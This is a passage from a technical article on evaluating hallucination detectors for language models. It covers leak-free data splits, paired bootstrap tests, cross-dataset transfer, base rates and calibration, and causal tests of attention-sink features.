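Answers that share a question or a source text must stay on the same side of the split, or the detector can learn the topic instead of the error. Volodichev and colleagues kept such answers together and also grouped contexts in HaluBench that shared at least 30% of their five-word sequences. Shuffling the labels also checks for leaks. The ROC-AUC should then be close to 0.5, as van Dijk found for his detector.

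A comparison of two detectors should use the difference between their scores on each test part. Suppose one detector scores 0.78, 0.85, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.83 on five parts, and another scores 0.77, 0.84, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.82. Each detector's scores differ from their mean by about 0.03 on average, but the first detector is better on every part, by 0.01 or 0.02. The five differences are not fully independent, because the training parts overlap, so a standard significance test would overstate the evidence that the first detector is better.

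Volodichev and colleagues compared detectors with a paired bootstrap. They resampled the test groups with replacement 100,000 times and calculated the difference between two detectors each time. Because they made 12 comparisons for every added set of features, they also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for significance. On RAGTruth QA, which has only 150 test groups, even an F1 gain of 0.044 was not significant.

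### Transfer to other data

A detector that relies on features of one dataset performs much worse on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where Llama-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors' ROC-AUC fell from 0.699–0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.485–0.552 on SQuAD, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Settings chosen for one dataset can also work poorly on another. On a third dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B scored 0.622 using settings chosen for Dolly, but 0.501 using settings chosen for RAGTruth.

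The drop on SQuAD overstates what the detectors lost, because much of their success on RAGTruth came from the mix of tasks. The linear probe scored 0.795 on all tasks together but only 0.638 to 0.690 on each task separately. The labelling also changed, from human annotators on RAGTruth to a language model judging the answers on SQuAD.

Rathmayr and colleagues had better results with hidden states. Their probes, also trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. One reason may be that they averaged the hidden states over the whole answer, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe used only the last token. But the high scores on questions could partly reflect answer length. Hallucinated answers to questions tend to be longer in RAGTruth, and much longer in HaluEval, so a probe that relied on length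 would appear to transfer well.

The most direct evidence on published attention detectors comes from a test by Volodichev and colleagues on the six sources of filtered HaluBench. They ran the texts through Qwen3-8B as a proxy. They chose each detector's settings, such as the layer or heads, on one source and then tested it on all six. RAUQ, which uses attention to the previous token, had no settings to choose. INTRYGUE adjusts an entropy-based measure of uncertainty according to the activity of induction heads, and they also tested its sink-rate term as a separate detector. The table averages the published ROC-AUC values over the six sources used for fitting.

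| Detector | Same source | Other five sources |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| Sink rate | 0.645 | 0.608 |
| LLM-Check | 0.622 | 0.568 |
| TOHA | 0.612 | 0.553 |
| Lookback Lens (variant) | 0.662 | 0.505 |

INTRYGUE kept nearly all of its average performance, but its results varied widely between sources. Its ROC-AUC was up to 0.92 on HaluEval but only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Values that far below 0.5 mean the score mostly ranked correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, no detector exceeded 0.53. A single average would hide a reversal like the one on DROP, so evaluations should report results separately for each domain.

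The Lookback Lens variant averaged the ratios of at most ten heads, while the original trains a probe on all heads, so the original might transfer better. Fitting the variant on more sources did little to help, and it averaged 0.53 with settings chosen on the other five sources. Each source had only 138 to 166 test answers, and a typical 95% interval was ±0.09.

The evidence doesn't settle whether attention features transfer better or worse than hidden states. The hidden-state tests used trained probes on some datasets, while the attention test mostly used single scores on different datasets. A fair comparison would train probes on both inputs from the same proxy and the same answers, then test both on new domains after controlling for length. Van Dijk left such a test of his attention probe to future work, but he found that no head was selected on all four of his datasets. This suggests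 the probe's coefficients are at least partly specific to each dataset. Until better evidence exists, a detector needs labelled test answers from the domain where it will be used.

### Base rates and calibration

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and raises a false alarm for 20% of correct answers. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, then

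$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17$$

so only about 17% of alarms are right. The same detector looks very different on a benchmark with more hallucinations:

| Share of answers hallucinated | Correct alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 35% | 280 | 130 | 68% |
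| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

ROC-AUC would not show this difference, because it doesn't depend on the share of hallucinated answers. F1 does, and in the example it falls from 0.74 when 35% of answers are hallucinated to 0.44 when 10% are. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar fall with a threshold of 0.5. Their largest probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole test set, where 35% of answers were hallucinated, but about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% were. The probe also ranked these two models' answers less accurately, so the lower hallucination rate was not the only cause.

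A threshold chosen on a benchmark is therefore likely to be wrong elsewhere. If 5% of answers are hallucinations and the detector in the example catches 80% of them, at least half of its alarms will be right only if it raises false alarms for no more than 4.2% of correct answers. If no threshold achieves this, the user has to accept more missed hallucinations or more wasted checks. Where people review the flagged answers, the threshold may depend on how many they can review.

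To weigh these costs answer by answer, the detector needs to be calibrated. This means that among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.3, about 30% should be hallucinated. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ answers into bins by predicted probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar p_b - f_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average predicted probability and $f_b$ is the share that are hallucinated. For the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, the error was 0.073 to 0.088 on all answers together but reached 0.121 on individual tasks.

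Many probes give both classes equal total weight in training, so their outputs resemble probabilities for data with 50% hallucinations. If only the base rate differs in use, multiplying the odds corrects them. For a new rate of 5%, an output of 0.8 becomes

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.21, \qquad p = \frac{0.21}{1.21} \approx 0.17$$

The correction fails if hallucinations look different in the new setting, and the detector then needs recalibrating on labelled answers from that setting. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, a random sample of 1,000 answers will include only about 50 of them. If the detector catches 40 of those 50, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%.

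If a detector's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. If a missed hallucination is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag every answer with a probability of hallucination above $1/(1+9) = 0.1$.

### Changes to the model or the prompt

A probe's coefficients are tied to the heads or hidden-state entries of one model, so a new model requires retraining the probe even if the number of features stays the same. If a separate proxy model supplies the features, replacing the proxy requires retraining, while replacing the generator matters less. Adding gated attention, or in some models just dropping the BOS token, can leave few sinks to measure and so remove the signal the detector uses.

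Prompt templates affect detectors too. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a detector based on the entropy of sampled answers, which has no trained coefficients. The detector's average ROC-AUC rose from 0.617 to 0.759 when Llama-3.1-8B received five worked examples in the prompt. The examples changed the answers as well as the detector's input, so a published score may not apply under a different prompt.

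The practical test is to run the detector on the same few hundred labelled answers after every change. If its scores shift, the inputs have changed and the detector needs retraining. A new generator or prompt also requires newly labelled answers, because the model may make different kinds of errors.

### From correlation to cause

Passing all these checks would show that a detector's features predict hallucinations, but not that they cause them. A difficult question could cause both unusual attention and a wrong answer, even if changing the attention would not have prevented the error. Van Dijk's result with the prompt alone fits this explanation. Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but an early wrong word, for example, could still affect both the later attention and the final answer.

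An experiment that changes sinks during generation, as described for SinkProbe, could test for a causal effect. It should use the same questions with and without the change, and the people judging the answers should not know which version they are reading. It also needs a control that changes ordinary tokens' attention or value vectors by the same amount, because any disturbance of that size might affect the answers.

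Blocking attention to sinks can ruin a model's predictions in general, so an increase in hallucinations would be weak evidence about their normal cause. A decrease would be stronger evidence, provided that the model doesn't simply refuse more questions or give vaguer answers. To detect a drop in the hallucination rate from 20% to 15%, a test comparing two separate groups would need about 900 answers in each to succeed 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.
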